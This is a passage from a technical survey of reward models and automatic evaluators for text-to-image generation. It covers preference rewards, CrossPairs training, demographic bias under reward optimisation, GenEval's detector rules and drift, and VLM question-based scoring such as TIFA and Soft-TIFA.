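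The last row is a VLM with no preference training. Su and colleagues asked it "Is this a good image of:" followed by the caption, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. HPSv3 scores 10 points higher than this model on human choices but 17 points lower on Winoground. It also scores lower on every other test except CountBench. Su and colleagues say HPSv3 was fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but HPSv3's developers named the earlier Qwen2-VL, so some of the gap may come from a difference in starting models. A controlled run avoids this problem by comparing the same model before and after preference training. When Su and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter VLM, Qwen3-2B, on the ImageReward comparisons, its accuracy on human choices rose from 55.3% to 66.3%, but its mean on the eight tests fell from 85.4% to 78.4%. The mean for a second small VLM, SmolVLM2, fell from 76.1% to 69.4%.

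The test results call for some caution because the test compares captions for a fixed image, while preference training compares images made from one prompt and never compares two prompts. Suppose image A shows a cup to the left of a plate and image B shows it to the right. A reward model could score A and B at 1 and 0 for the prompt "left", and at 5 and 6 for the prompt "right". It ranks the correct image higher for both prompts, which is all that selection or reinforcement learning needs. But image A scores higher with the false caption than with the true one, so the model gets only half of the fixed-image comparisons right. Near-chance results therefore do not prove that a reward model cannot distinguish left from right. Tests that compare several images for the same prompt are also needed, and Su and colleagues ran those.

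### Why ordinary preference pairs allow this

The two images in a preference pair usually differ in style, artifacts and content all at once. Su and colleagues make the consequence precise by splitting the reward into two parts. Let $\bar r(x)$ be the average score of image $x$ over many prompts, and let $\tilde r(x,c) = r(x,c) - \bar r(x)$ be the remainder, which depends on how well the image fits prompt $c$. For a chosen image $x_w$ and a rejected image $x_l$, the gap that enters the Bradley-Terry loss is

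$$\big[\bar r(x_w)-\bar r(x_l)\big] + \big[\tilde r(x_w,c)-\tilde r(x_l,c)\big]$$

The loss depends only on the sum. If the chosen image is usually the more attractive one, the network can fit most of the votes with the first bracket, and training does little to improve the second. Collecting more pairs of the same kind does not change this.

An untuned VLM already has the ability that the second bracket needs, so Su and colleagues first tried to protect it during preference training. They used Qwen3-2B and the ImageReward comparisons throughout. One approach was to limit how much training could change the network, either with low-rank updates, which adjust each weight matrix through a much smaller set of numbers, or by tuning only the last four layers. These versions kept slightly more visual understanding than the standard one but still had far less than the untuned model, and they predicted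 human choices somewhat less accurately. Early checkpoints had even worse visual understanding than later ones, so stopping sooner would not have helped.

They also averaged the weights of the tuned and untuned networks in different proportions. No mixture beat the fully tuned network on human choices. On the visual tests, the mixtures, especially those with only a small share of the tuned weights, did worse than a straight line between the two networks' accuracies would predict.

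Calibration came closer. This method drops the separate scoring layer and applies the Bradley-Terry loss directly to the VLM's probability of "yes". Visual understanding stayed near its original level, but accuracy at predicting human choices ended about 2 points below the standard method. One reason may be that the difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. Since $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, the model can never predict that more than about 73% of people will prefer one image, even when nearly everyone does.

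### Training on pairs that share an image

The method that worked changed the data. Su and colleagues added what they call CrossPairs, each of which consists of one image $x$, a true caption $c_w$ and a false caption $c_l$. The loss is the usual one, but the average score $\bar r(x)$ now appears on both sides and cancels:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,c_w)-r(x,c_l)\big) = -\log\sigma\big(\tilde r(x,c_w)-\tilde r(x,c_l)\big)$$

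The network can reduce this loss only by relating the caption to the picture. The pairs also determine how scores for different prompts compare, which ordinary preference data do not.

Making CrossPairs requires no new images or annotators. The researchers took labelled images from five public datasets and used rules to make the captions false. They changed a count by one, turned "left" into "right", or swapped the colours of two objects. This produced about 37,000 pairs, which they mixed with about 120,000 ordinary comparisons from ImageReward. The next table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-2B in per cent before training, after training on ordinary pairs alone, and after training on the mixture.

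| Test | Untuned | Ordinary pairs | With CrossPairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human choices | 55.3 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| Mean of eight visual tests | 85.4 | 78.4 | 85.3 |
| Winoground | 75.9 | 66.8 | 71.6 |
| WhatsUp | 91.2 | 73.2 | 92.2 |
| CV-Bench, relations | 87.3 | 78.9 | 74.5 |
| CV-Bench, counting | 60.4 | 59.0 | 71.7 |

The mean recovers almost completely without lowering accuracy on human choices, but the results vary by benchmark. Counting improves well beyond the untuned model, while Winoground regains only about half of its loss and CV-Bench relations get worse. The gains are largest where the falsified captions resemble the test. The format of the pairs matters as well as the pictures. Using the same five datasets for ordinary question answering alongside the preference training brought the mean to only 82.2% and lowered accuracy on human choices to 65.2%.

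A test on generated images avoids both the resemblance and the problem of comparing scores across prompts. In the alignment part of MJ-Bench, people marked which of two images better matched the same prompt. CrossPairs raised accuracy there from 62.4% to 68.0% overall and from 66.1% to 75.0% for counting. Accuracy also rose by 7 points for prompts about actions, which none of the falsified captions targeted.

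Su and colleagues then used the reward models to choose the best of 50 images for each GenEval prompt. With SD-Turbo, a fast one-step generator, their model chose a correct image for 64.5% of the prompts, against 62.4% for HPSv3, the runner-up. With FLUX.1-Schnell, their model reached 78.1% and plain CLIP came second at 75.7%. PickScore and HPSv2, which are CLIP models with preference training added, reached only about 72% with the same generator. The average lead of Su and colleagues' model over the seven other rewards was about 4 points, but with only four candidates per prompt, its lead over the best competitor was within sampling noise. PickScore hardly improved between 4 candidates and 50, although some of the extra images were correct.

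The difference between the two reward models was much larger when they were used to train the generator. The experiment used DiffusionNFT to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts from Pick-a-Pic, and used GenEval only to measure the result. GenEval accuracy rose to 61.5% after 50 iterations when the reward model's training data included CrossPairs. It fell from about 46% at iteration 10 to about 39% at iteration 50 with an otherwise identical reward model trained on ordinary pairs alone. When the same two reward models only selected finished images, the gap between them was small and not always in the same direction, so selection is a weak test of whether a reward is safe to train on.

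Training with CrossPairs gave an average advantage of 5.5 points on GenEval across the reward models compared. Both versions of the trained Stable Diffusion model had the same automatic aesthetic score, 6.42, so by that measure composition improved without lowering aesthetic quality. In one sample that shows the failure CrossPairs are meant to prevent, the prompt asked for a flat vector logo on a white background, but the generator trained with HPSv3 produced a photorealistic portrait on black.

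### When added detail lowers the score

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, describe what seems to be the reverse fault: scores based on CLIP and BLIP depend too much on how closely an image matches its prompt. They had a language model expand short prompts into detailed ones, generated images from both versions with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, and compared the average scores. Images from the detailed prompts scored lower on CLIP (0.326 against 0.340), on BLIP's image-text matching score (0.757 against 0.831) and on ImageReward (0.914 against 0.955). The average score from an aesthetic predictor that ignores the prompt rose from 6.56 to 6.78.

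Their explanation treats the image as a quantity of information. One part, $I(v;t)$, is shared with the text, and the other, $I(v\mid t)$, is everything else in the picture, such as texture, atmosphere and background. They then approximate CLIP's similarity score as

$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t)+I(v\mid t)\big)}}$$

Suppose the text holds 4 units of information and the image contains exactly those 4. The score is $4/\sqrt{16} = 1$. If another image shows the same 4 units plus 12 units of unrequested detail, the score drops to $4/\sqrt{64} = 0.5$, even though the image still contains everything the user asked for. The formula is an analogy, since CLIP compares two vectors and doesn't measure information, but it does predict the direction of the change.

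The effect is weak in the reward models with the most preference training. HPSv2 scores fell only from 0.277 to 0.276, and PickScore from 22.03 to 22.01. In another test, Ba and colleagues compared the image that a Pick-a-Pic user had chosen with one that a newer generator made from an expanded prompt. PickScore ranked the new image higher 75% of the time, HPSv2 72%, ImageReward 58% and CLIP 53%. PickScore therefore usually scores the richer image higher when a better generator also made it.

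Ba and colleagues assumed that the enriched image in each pair was better and did not have people judge the pairs. Someone who typed a short prompt may have wanted a plain picture. A separate comparison supports the assumption indirectly. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts and preferred a generator trained on the team's new image-only reward to the original generator 71% of the time. That reward was trained to rank the enriched images highest, so people do seem to like the images it scores highly. The team's other reward does use the prompt, but its training labels stop rising once CLIP similarity reaches a threshold, so that extra detail is not penalised. Training on this second reward raised the GenEval score from 0.69 to 0.71, while training on PickScore lowered it to 0.66.

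The two diagnoses are compatible because a CLIP-style score depends much more on which things appear in the picture than on how they are arranged. The score can therefore drop for an unrequested mountain range, yet not drop at all when the cup is on the wrong side of the plate.

### Changes to the people in the picture

A prompt such as "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital" leaves the doctor's race and gender open, so a measure of image quality should not depend on them. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models' scores do. They used three frozen generators that turn noise into an image in one step. Starting from a noise array $\epsilon$, they followed the reward's gradient to find noise that produced a higher-scoring image for the same prompt. As a neutral comparison, they repeated the procedure with a rule that only increases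 fine detail and is not learned from data.

The prompts used to test for sexualisation specified who was in the picture, as in "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone", and did not ask for undressing. An automatic classifier labelled images before and after optimisation as neutral or sexualised to some degree. PickScore had the largest effect, raising the rate of images labelled sexualised by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The share of the body shown as bare skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. One plausible source is the voting behind PickScore, in which anonymous users followed no guidelines, whereas ImageReward's annotators were told to mark down harmful content.

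To study race and gender, the researchers first searched for noise that made a neutral prompt produce, for example, an Asian female doctor. They then optimised that noise against each reward and classified the person again. The table shows the percentage of images classified as White after optimisation, grouped by their initial classification.

| Reward | Asian at start | Black at start | Latino at start | White at start |
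|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 93.2 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 99.1 |
| ImageReward | 83.7 | 80.5 | 64.1 | 96.7 |
| CLIP | 40.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 | 86.6 |
| PickScore | 30.6 | 8.0 | 24.4 | 78.4 |
| Neutral rule | 15.0 | 10.4 | 33.3 | 90.3 |

These numbers need to be compared with the neutral rule, which shows that some faces change category under any optimisation, perhaps because the noise that produced them was unusual. PickScore is not far from that baseline overall, while HPS and ImageReward are far above it. Minimising the HPS score instead turned only 24% of the Black subjects White. Optimising for ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men, and optimising for CLIP turned more than 26%.

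The classifier is a weak point. It assigns each image to the nearest of eight averages of CLIP features, computed from portraits of people who had reported their own race and gender. Optimising a CLIP-based reward such as HPS could in principle change those features more than it changes the visible face. But ImageReward, which is built on BLIP, shows the same pattern, as does a second experiment without optimisation. In that experiment, Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of images that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest on average, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". For prompts that named an occupation, the reward models tended to score male faces higher for jobs that mostly men hold in the United States, and female faces higher for jobs that mostly women hold. The images also differed occasionally in earrings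 or background, but such details are unlikely to follow employment statistics.

The experiments show the direction of the reward gradient, but they changed only the starting noise, so they do not show how far training on these rewards would shift a generator.

### Agreement with people on recent images

Most reward models were trained on images from generators that are now old. In *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) built a harder test from the output of newer generators, including GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Its text-to-image part has 1,000 pairs. Nine VLMs first judged each candidate pair in both orders, and the team discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the judgements agreed. Three professional annotators rated the rest. The team then removed pairs on which the annotators differed widely or had no clear preference, which left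 about half of those rated. On the remaining text-to-image pairs, annotators agreed with one another 95.3% of the time.

In August 2026, Kan and colleagues ran newer models on the same pairs. The results below are theirs, except for ImageReward, which Hu and colleagues measured.

| Model | Kind | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | general VLM | 74.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | general VLM | 72.7 |
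| RubricRM, 9 billion | preference-trained, writes criteria | 72.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | general VLM | 70.8 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | preference-trained, writes an assessment | 69.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | general VLM | 67.5 |
| HPSv3 | preference-trained, single score | 60.2 |
| PickScore | preference-trained, single score | 57.6 |
| HPSv2 | preference-trained, single score | 55.0 |
| ImageReward | preference-trained, single score | 54.0 |

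All four single-score models perform closer to chance than to the annotators. Preference training still helps somewhat, since Hu and colleagues measured only 50.4% for an untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They suggest that the older reward models do badly because these images are unlike their training images.

Pairs of images from the same generator, the kind that reinforcement learning compares, are even harder to judge. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of pairs from two different generators but on 70.4% of pairs from the same one. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 71.0% and 59.1%. Accuracy on the benchmark also predicts how well a model selects images, at least among general VLMs. When Hu and colleagues had seven of them pick the best of eight images, the more accurate judges picked images that scored higher on a separate benchmark, with a correlation above 0.8. But that benchmark is scored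 automatically, so the result does not show that people would have liked the selected images more.

Disagreement among people limits how accurately a reward model can predict their votes. If 60 of 100 people prefer the first image in every pair, even a perfect model of the public can predict only 60% of individual votes. Two annotators agreed only 65% of the time on the ImageReward test set, so many of HPSv3's errors there may reflect disagreement among people. But its 60.2% on Multimodal RewardBench 2 is a real shortfall, because people found those choices clear. Kan and colleagues measured the effect of disagreement on GenAI-Bench, an older set of votes. Three experts relabelled the pairs, and the team kept only those on which all three agreed with each other and with the original label. On the remaining pairs, HPSv3's accuracy rose from 70.9% to 81.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 73.9% to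 84.8%.

Removing disputed pairs makes errors easier to recognise, but it also removes the cases in which taste matters most. A high score on the remaining pairs does not show whether a reward model would score the two images in a disputed pair almost equally or strongly favour one group's choice.

An overall vote also gives little weight to some of the things a prompt asks for. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) had more than 40 AI researchers compare images on six attributes and overall. The overall ratings followed aesthetics closely but correlated only weakly with whether the requested objects were present. In many pairs, both images may have contained the objects, which would weaken the correlation even if people cared about them. Either way, a model could predict such votes well without checking for the objects.

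Scoring reward models by their agreement with voters can even reward the biases that Abdel Magid and colleagues measured. If voters tend to choose the image with more bare skin, a reward model that learns this tendency predicts their votes more accurately.

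## Checking composition with an object detector

Preference rewards are unreliable on counts and positions, so developers often measure composition separately. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) introduced a benchmark that does this with an object detector. The benchmark became a standard test for new generators, and later a training reward.

### From a templated prompt to pass or fail

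GenEval has 553 prompts in six tasks. A script writes them by filling templates with random choices from 80 everyday objects, ten colours, the numbers two to four, and four positions. The 80 objects are the categories of COCO, a collection of labelled photographs commonly used to train detectors. The script also records what each image must contain, so checking the image doesn't require a model to interpret the prompt.

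| Task | Prompts | Example | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a photo of a backpack | The detector finds a backpack |
| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a book and a laptop | It finds both |
| Counting | 80 | a photo of four giraffes | It finds exactly four |
| Colours | 94 | a photo of a red bicycle | It finds a bicycle, and the colour check returns red |
| Position | 100 | a photo of a dog right of a teddy bear | It finds both, and the dog's box is far enough to the right |
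| Attribute binding | 100 | a photo of a green bus and a purple microwave | It finds both, each in its own colour |

GenEval's detector is Mask2Former, trained on COCO. For each object it finds, it outputs a category, a confidence between 0 and 1, a bounding box and a mask of the object's pixels. GenEval normally keeps detections with a confidence above 0.3. When an image contains several objects of the same type, this threshold keeps too many extra low-confidence boxes, so Ghosh and colleagues raised it to 0.9 for counting. Agreement with human annotators then rose from 0.37 to 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Outside the counting task, GenEval doesn't penalize extra objects, so an image with three books and two laptops is marked correct for "a photo of a book and a laptop".

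To check a colour, GenEval crops the image to the object's box and paints everything outside the mask grey. It then uses CLIP to compare the crop with phrases such as "a photo of a red bicycle" for each of the ten colours, and takes the closest match as the object's colour. Isolating the object matters most for attribute binding, where two objects have different colours. Kappa on this task was 0.01 with the whole image and 0.49 with the masked crop.

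Position depends only on the boxes. If objects A and B have box centres $x_A$ and $x_B$ and box widths $w_A$ and $w_B$, then B is to the right of A when

$$x_B - x_A > 0.1\,(w_A + w_B)$$

If both boxes are 200 pixels wide, their centres must be more than 40 pixels apart. The rules for the other three directions have the same form, with heights replacing widths for "above" and "below". Without this margin, an image of two merged objects could pass because of a tiny offset.

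An image scores 1 if every requested element is right and 0 otherwise. GenEval averages these scores within each task and then across the six tasks. Ghosh and colleagues compared the scores with the judgments of five annotators on each of 1,200 images. A third of the images came from a web collection and the rest from two generators of that period, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and IF-XL. GenEval agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, compared with 88% between two annotators. On images where all five annotators agreed, GenEval matched them 91% of the time.

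### Turning the test into a graded reward

A pass-or-fail score gives little training signal on hard prompts. If a generator gets a prompt right 2% of the time, a group of 24 images contains no correct one about 62% of the time. Every image then scores 0, and the group advantages vanish. In Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues therefore gave credit for partial success. Their reward for counting is

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{found}} - N_{\text{requested}}|}{N_{\text{requested}}}$$

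This formula gives the rewards in the earlier giraffe example, where three giraffes instead of four scored 0.75. Five giraffes also score 0.75. An error of one lowers the reward more when the requested number is smaller, so one dog instead of two scores 0.5.

The printed formula has no lower limit and becomes negative when the detector finds more than twice the requested number. If the prompt asks for two dogs and the detector finds eight, the reward is $1 - 6/2 = -2$. This outlier also changes the advantages of the other images in its group. Suppose four images show two, one, three and eight dogs, with rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and −2. The mean is 0, so the images with one and three dogs both get an advantage of 0.43, although both show the wrong number. With a floor at zero, their advantages would be 0, and the correct image's advantage would rise from 0.85 to 1.41.

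For position and colour, an image gets part of the reward for having the right number of objects and the rest if their position or colour is also right. Liu and colleagues do not state the split. If it were even, an image of a dog on the wrong side of a teddy bear would get 0.5, and an image of a dog with no teddy bear would get nothing. This means the generator can learn to produce both objects before it learns to arrange them.

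The training prompts came from GenEval's own scripts. Liu and colleagues removed any that matched a test prompt, including those that named the same two objects in the opposite order. They used more prompts for the tasks that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium did worst, with seven position prompts for every five on counting, three on attribute binding, one on colours and one on two objects. They used none for single objects.

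Training raised the overall GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95, above the 0.84 of GPT-4o, OpenAI's much larger model. Dropping the KL penalty hurt image quality and did not raise the score further.

### Composition or the template

The test prompts used the same templates and object names as the training prompts, and the same detector scored both, so a score of 0.95 could reflect a narrow skill. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained another copy of the generator on prompts that named only 60 of the 80 object classes and evaluated it on the other 20.

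| Task | Standard test, before | Standard test, after | Unseen objects, before | Unseen objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Attribute binding | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

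Most of the improvement carried over to the unseen objects, so the generator did more than memorise how to draw particular pairs. However, the test used the same prompt wording and the same detector as training, so it gives little evidence about other ways of phrasing a request.

Liu and colleagues also tested the generator on prompts for five or six objects after training it on prompts for two to four. Accuracy on these larger counts rose from 0.13 to 0.48, so the improvement in counting extended beyond the training range, but the generator still failed more than half the time.

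A third test used T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with different objects, relations and phrasing. It scores each category on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the image plane | 0.285 | 0.545 |
| Position in depth | 0.374 | 0.447 |
| Number | 0.593 | 0.675 |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 |
| Colour | 0.799 | 0.838 |
| Non-spatial relations | 0.315 | 0.320 |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 |

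The gain is by far the largest for two-dimensional positions such as "left of", which made up the largest share of the training prompts. Scores for non-spatial relations hardly changed and scores for texture fell slightly. GenEval rewards neither. The generator seems to have learned more than the template, but mainly the skills that the reward measured. Part of the gain may also come from images whose objects are easier to detect, since the original T2I-CompBench also relies on detectors and image-text matching models.

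### How the detector fell behind the generators

In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked whether GenEval still agrees with human judgments. They generated images for all 553 prompts with eight generators, and three annotators judged whether each image matched its prompt. For six of the generators, they repeated this with expanded prompts, which turn a short request into a detailed description. The table gives the percentage of images that passed.

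| Generator | GenEval | People | GenEval, expanded prompts | People, expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
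| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

Kamath and colleagues call this growing gap "benchmark drift". It arises because the evaluator stays fixed while the images it scores change. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image the gap reaches 17.7 points, though papers often report improvements of only 2 or 3 points on GenEval. The errors also change the ranking. With the original prompts, people ranked Gemini first, but GenEval ranked it behind Qwen-Image and Bagel. With expanded prompts, people passed about 95% or more of the images from the four newest generators, so the benchmark can now do little to distinguish them.

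The original agreement may have been weaker than the first two rows suggest. In their own study, Ghosh and colleagues reported that Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 57% with human raters and 50% on GenEval, while IF-XL scored 72% and 61%. The human scores came from a sample of 100 prompts, so the comparison is rough, but GenEval may have been too strict from the start. The large gap for recent generators is better established than the exact amount of drift.

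Some errors come from the detector's training data, COCO, where dining tables usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. When Bagel generated a clear picture of a lone dining table, the detector labelled it a bench. It also labelled a toothbrush above a bus as a bird, probably because toothbrushes in COCO are mostly in bathrooms or people's hands, while birds are often in the sky. Ghosh and colleagues had earlier found errors on clip art, on overlapping objects of the same type, and on the colours of objects with holes, where the mask can include the background.

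Other errors come from the rules and would remain with a perfect detector. Kamath and colleagues give the example of a suitcase under a table. Suppose both stand on the floor, and the table's box is 300 pixels tall and the suitcase's is 240. The centres of the boxes are only 30 pixels apart vertically, but the rule requires more than 54, so a correct image fails.

*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a system that generates an image, checks each requirement with its own set of vision tools, and edits or regenerates the image if a check fails. The system's images scored 90.0% on GenEval, which marked 227 of them as failures. Mun, Cho and Ok had GPT-5.5 check those 227 images as an independent VLM judge, and it judged that 190 of them (84%) satisfied the prompt.

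| Task | Failed by GenEval | Judged correct by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute binding | 90 | 75 |
| Colours | 41 | 29 |
| Counting | 41 | 35 |
| Position | 36 | 32 |
| Two objects | 16 | 16 |
| Single object | 3 | 3 |

The 84% is the share of failures that were GenEval's mistakes, not the share of correct images that GenEval fails. EPIC had already filtered out many wrong images, so GenEval's mistakes made up a large part of the remaining failures. A weaker generator would have more genuine failures, so the share would be lower. The audit also relied on one VLM and did not examine the images that GenEval passed.

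However, the human study supports the result. With expanded prompts, GenEval marked 17.9% of Gemini's images as incorrect, while people marked only 3.3% as incorrect. Even if GenEval caught every image that people rejected, it also rejected another 14.6% that were correct. At least four-fifths of its rejections for that generator were therefore wrong.

### What detector errors do in training

When a benchmark is used only for evaluation, wrongly failing some correct images lowers the score. In training, the same error gives those images a lower reward than others in their group. Suppose four images all show a correct dining table, but the detector labels the table in one of them a bench. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the advantages are 0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last. With a perfect detector, all four rewards would be equal and the group would have no effect on the generator.

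This problem gets worse as the generator improves. Early in training, most differences in reward within a group reflect real errors in the images. Once nearly all the images are correct, a larger share of the differences comes from the detector. Detector errors unrelated to an image's content mostly average out, though they slow training. A consistent error, such as missing dining tables in unfamiliar settings, pushes the generator towards views and settings common in COCO. If the detector misses the object in every image of a group, the rewards are all equal again and the generator learns nothing from that prompt.

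Passing a wrong image is potentially worse, because the generator can then earn the full reward without doing what the prompt asks. For example, the detector can merge overlapping animals into one box, so an image of five giraffes might pass when the prompt asks for four. If crowded images like this are easier to produce than four separate giraffes, training will make them more common, and the reward will not correct the error. There is less evidence about how often wrong images pass, since the EPIC audit covered only failures. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, however, GenEval's score was higher than the human score, so it must have passed more wrong images than it failed correct ones.

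The reward misses some faults. Kamath and colleagues told their annotators that an image of two dogs still matches the prompt "two dogs" if one of the dogs has two faces, and asked about quality separately. GenEval has no separate measure of quality, so a malformed dog does not lower the reward as long as the detector recognises two dogs.

These errors make Flow-GRPO's score of 0.95 harder to interpret. People accepted nearly all of Gemini's images from expanded prompts, yet those images scored only 0.82. This suggests that part of Flow-GRPO's gain could come from drawing objects in ways the detector recognises. But Mun and colleagues reached 0.96 without training on the detector, by generating 32 images per prompt with FLUX.2-Klein-9B, a newer open generator, and having a VLM choose the best. Liu and colleagues evaluated their Flow-GRPO generator with automatic scores, so it is unknown how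 much of its gain people would see.

### GenEval 2 and its replacement score

Kamath and colleagues designed GenEval 2 to be harder and less dependent on COCO. Half of its 40 objects are outside the COCO categories, counts go up to seven, and the prompts include materials, patterns, depth and actions such as chasing. Each of its 800 prompts contains three to ten atoms, where an atom is one object, attribute, count or relation, so "three pink pigs" has three atoms.

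In a human evaluation, the generator with the highest accuracy on individual atoms got 85.3% of them right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. If each atom had an independent 85% chance of being right, all ten atoms of a long prompt would be right about 20% of the time. Without prompt expansion, none of the eight generators got more than 4% of the longest prompts right.

The new score, Soft-TIFA, replaces the detector with a VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B. A template turns each atom into a question, such as "How many cows are in the image?", and the score uses the probability $p_i$ that the VLM assigns to the correct answer. For a prompt with $N$ atoms, there are two ways to average:

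$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i, \qquad \text{GM} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\Big)^{1/N}$$

The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates the share of atoms that the image matches, and the geometric mean (GM) estimates whether the image matches the whole prompt. One example prompt asks for four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows. The VLM gives a probability of 0.99 to five of the seven correct answers, but almost zero to the other two, which are the counts. The AM is 0.71 and the GM is 0.01.

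Given a random correct image and a random incorrect one, the geometric mean is higher for the correct image 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore, which uses the same VLM but a single question about the whole prompt. VQAScore lost more accuracy than Soft-TIFA on generators released after its VLM. Kamath and colleagues caution that Soft-TIFA may still drift over a longer period.

Soft-TIFA's absolute values are less reliable. People accepted 31.0% of Gemini's images for the original prompts, but the average geometric mean was 44.6%. Soft-TIFA scores actions too low. Across the four newest generators, people judged 65% of actions correct, but their average Soft-TIFA score was 31%. A generator trained on this score would therefore get too little credit for a correct picture of one animal chasing another.

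Developers can already use GenEval 2 as a reward, since the training library UniRL includes it among its built-in scorers. A generator trained this way could learn to exploit Qwen3-VL's errors, which would raise its official GenEval 2 score without improving its images. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) also has a second VLM, InternVL3.5-38B, answer the same questions about each image. Comparing the two models' answers can expose gains that depend on one model's mistakes, but not on mistakes both models make.

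## Judging composition with vision-language models

Unlike an object detector, a VLM can answer questions about almost anything visible, such as whether a dog is wet or a jacket is made of leather. To build a reward this way, developers have to decide which questions to ask about a prompt and how to combine the answers.

### Turning a prompt into questions

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the language model GPT-3 to write the questions. GPT-3 first lists the elements of the prompt, which for "A photo of three dogs" are "photo", "three" and "dogs". It then writes two questions about each element. For "three", it asks "are there three dogs?" (yes or no) and "how many dogs are there?" (1 to 4). A second language model answers every question from the prompt alone, and the pipeline drops questions on which the two models disagree. When people checked 1,000 of the remaining questions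 and answers, they found only 7 unreasonable.

A visual question-answering model, a forerunner of today's VLMs, then answers the $N$ questions from the image. The score is the share of its answers $a_i^{\text{image}}$ that match the expected answers $a_i$:

$$\text{TIFA}(x,c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[a_i^{\text{image}} = a_i\big]$$

This score had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human judgements, compared with 0.33 for CLIP similarity. The wrong answers show which parts of the prompt the generator missed.

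A plain list of questions works badly when an object is absent. If the prompt asks for a blue chair and the image has no chair, "Is the chair blue?" has no sensible answer, and the model may answer yes because something else is blue. Davidsonian Scene Graph (Cho et al., 2023) records which questions depend on which others, and skips a question unless every question it depends on was answered yes.

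VQAScore, from 2024, does without a list. It asks a VLM a single question, whether the image shows what the whole prompt describes, and uses the probability of "yes" as the score:

$$r(x,c) = P(\text{"yes"} \mid x,\ \text{"does this image show } c\text{?"})$$

This takes one call and gives a graded score, but a developer cannot tell from a score of 0.6 which requirement failed.

### One prompt through a question tree

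Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Arena-T2I Hard*, used questions with dependencies as a training reward. Before training starts, Gemini 3 Pro breaks each prompt into yes/no questions that each check one visible property. A question about an object's colour depends on the question of whether the object exists, and a question about a relation depends on the existence of both objects. During training, a VLM judge answers the questions for each image. The score $y_q$ of question $q$ is

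$$y_q = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any question that } q \text{ depends on scored } 0\\ 1 & \text{otherwise, if the judge answers yes}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the reward is the average of $y_q$ over all the questions.

The prompt "A red cat sitting on a blue chair" produces five questions. Suppose image A shows a red cat on a blue cushion, with no chair, and image B shows a red cat sitting on a green chair. Suppose also that the judge leniently treats the cushion in image A as the chair in the last two questions.

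| Question | Depends on | A, without dependencies | A, with dependencies | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a cat? | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Is the cat red? | cat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Is there a chair? | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Is the chair blue? | chair | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is the cat sitting on the chair? | cat, chair | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Without dependencies, the two images get the same reward, so training would not favour either. With them, image B scores twice as high.

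The dependencies also act as weights. An image loses three of the five points if the cat is missing, but only one if the colour is wrong. A missing object therefore lowers the score more when the prompt specifies more about it. Prompts that users typed on Arena have 18.5 questions on average, about 7 of which don't depend on any other question. In one extreme case, 52 questions depend on a single question.

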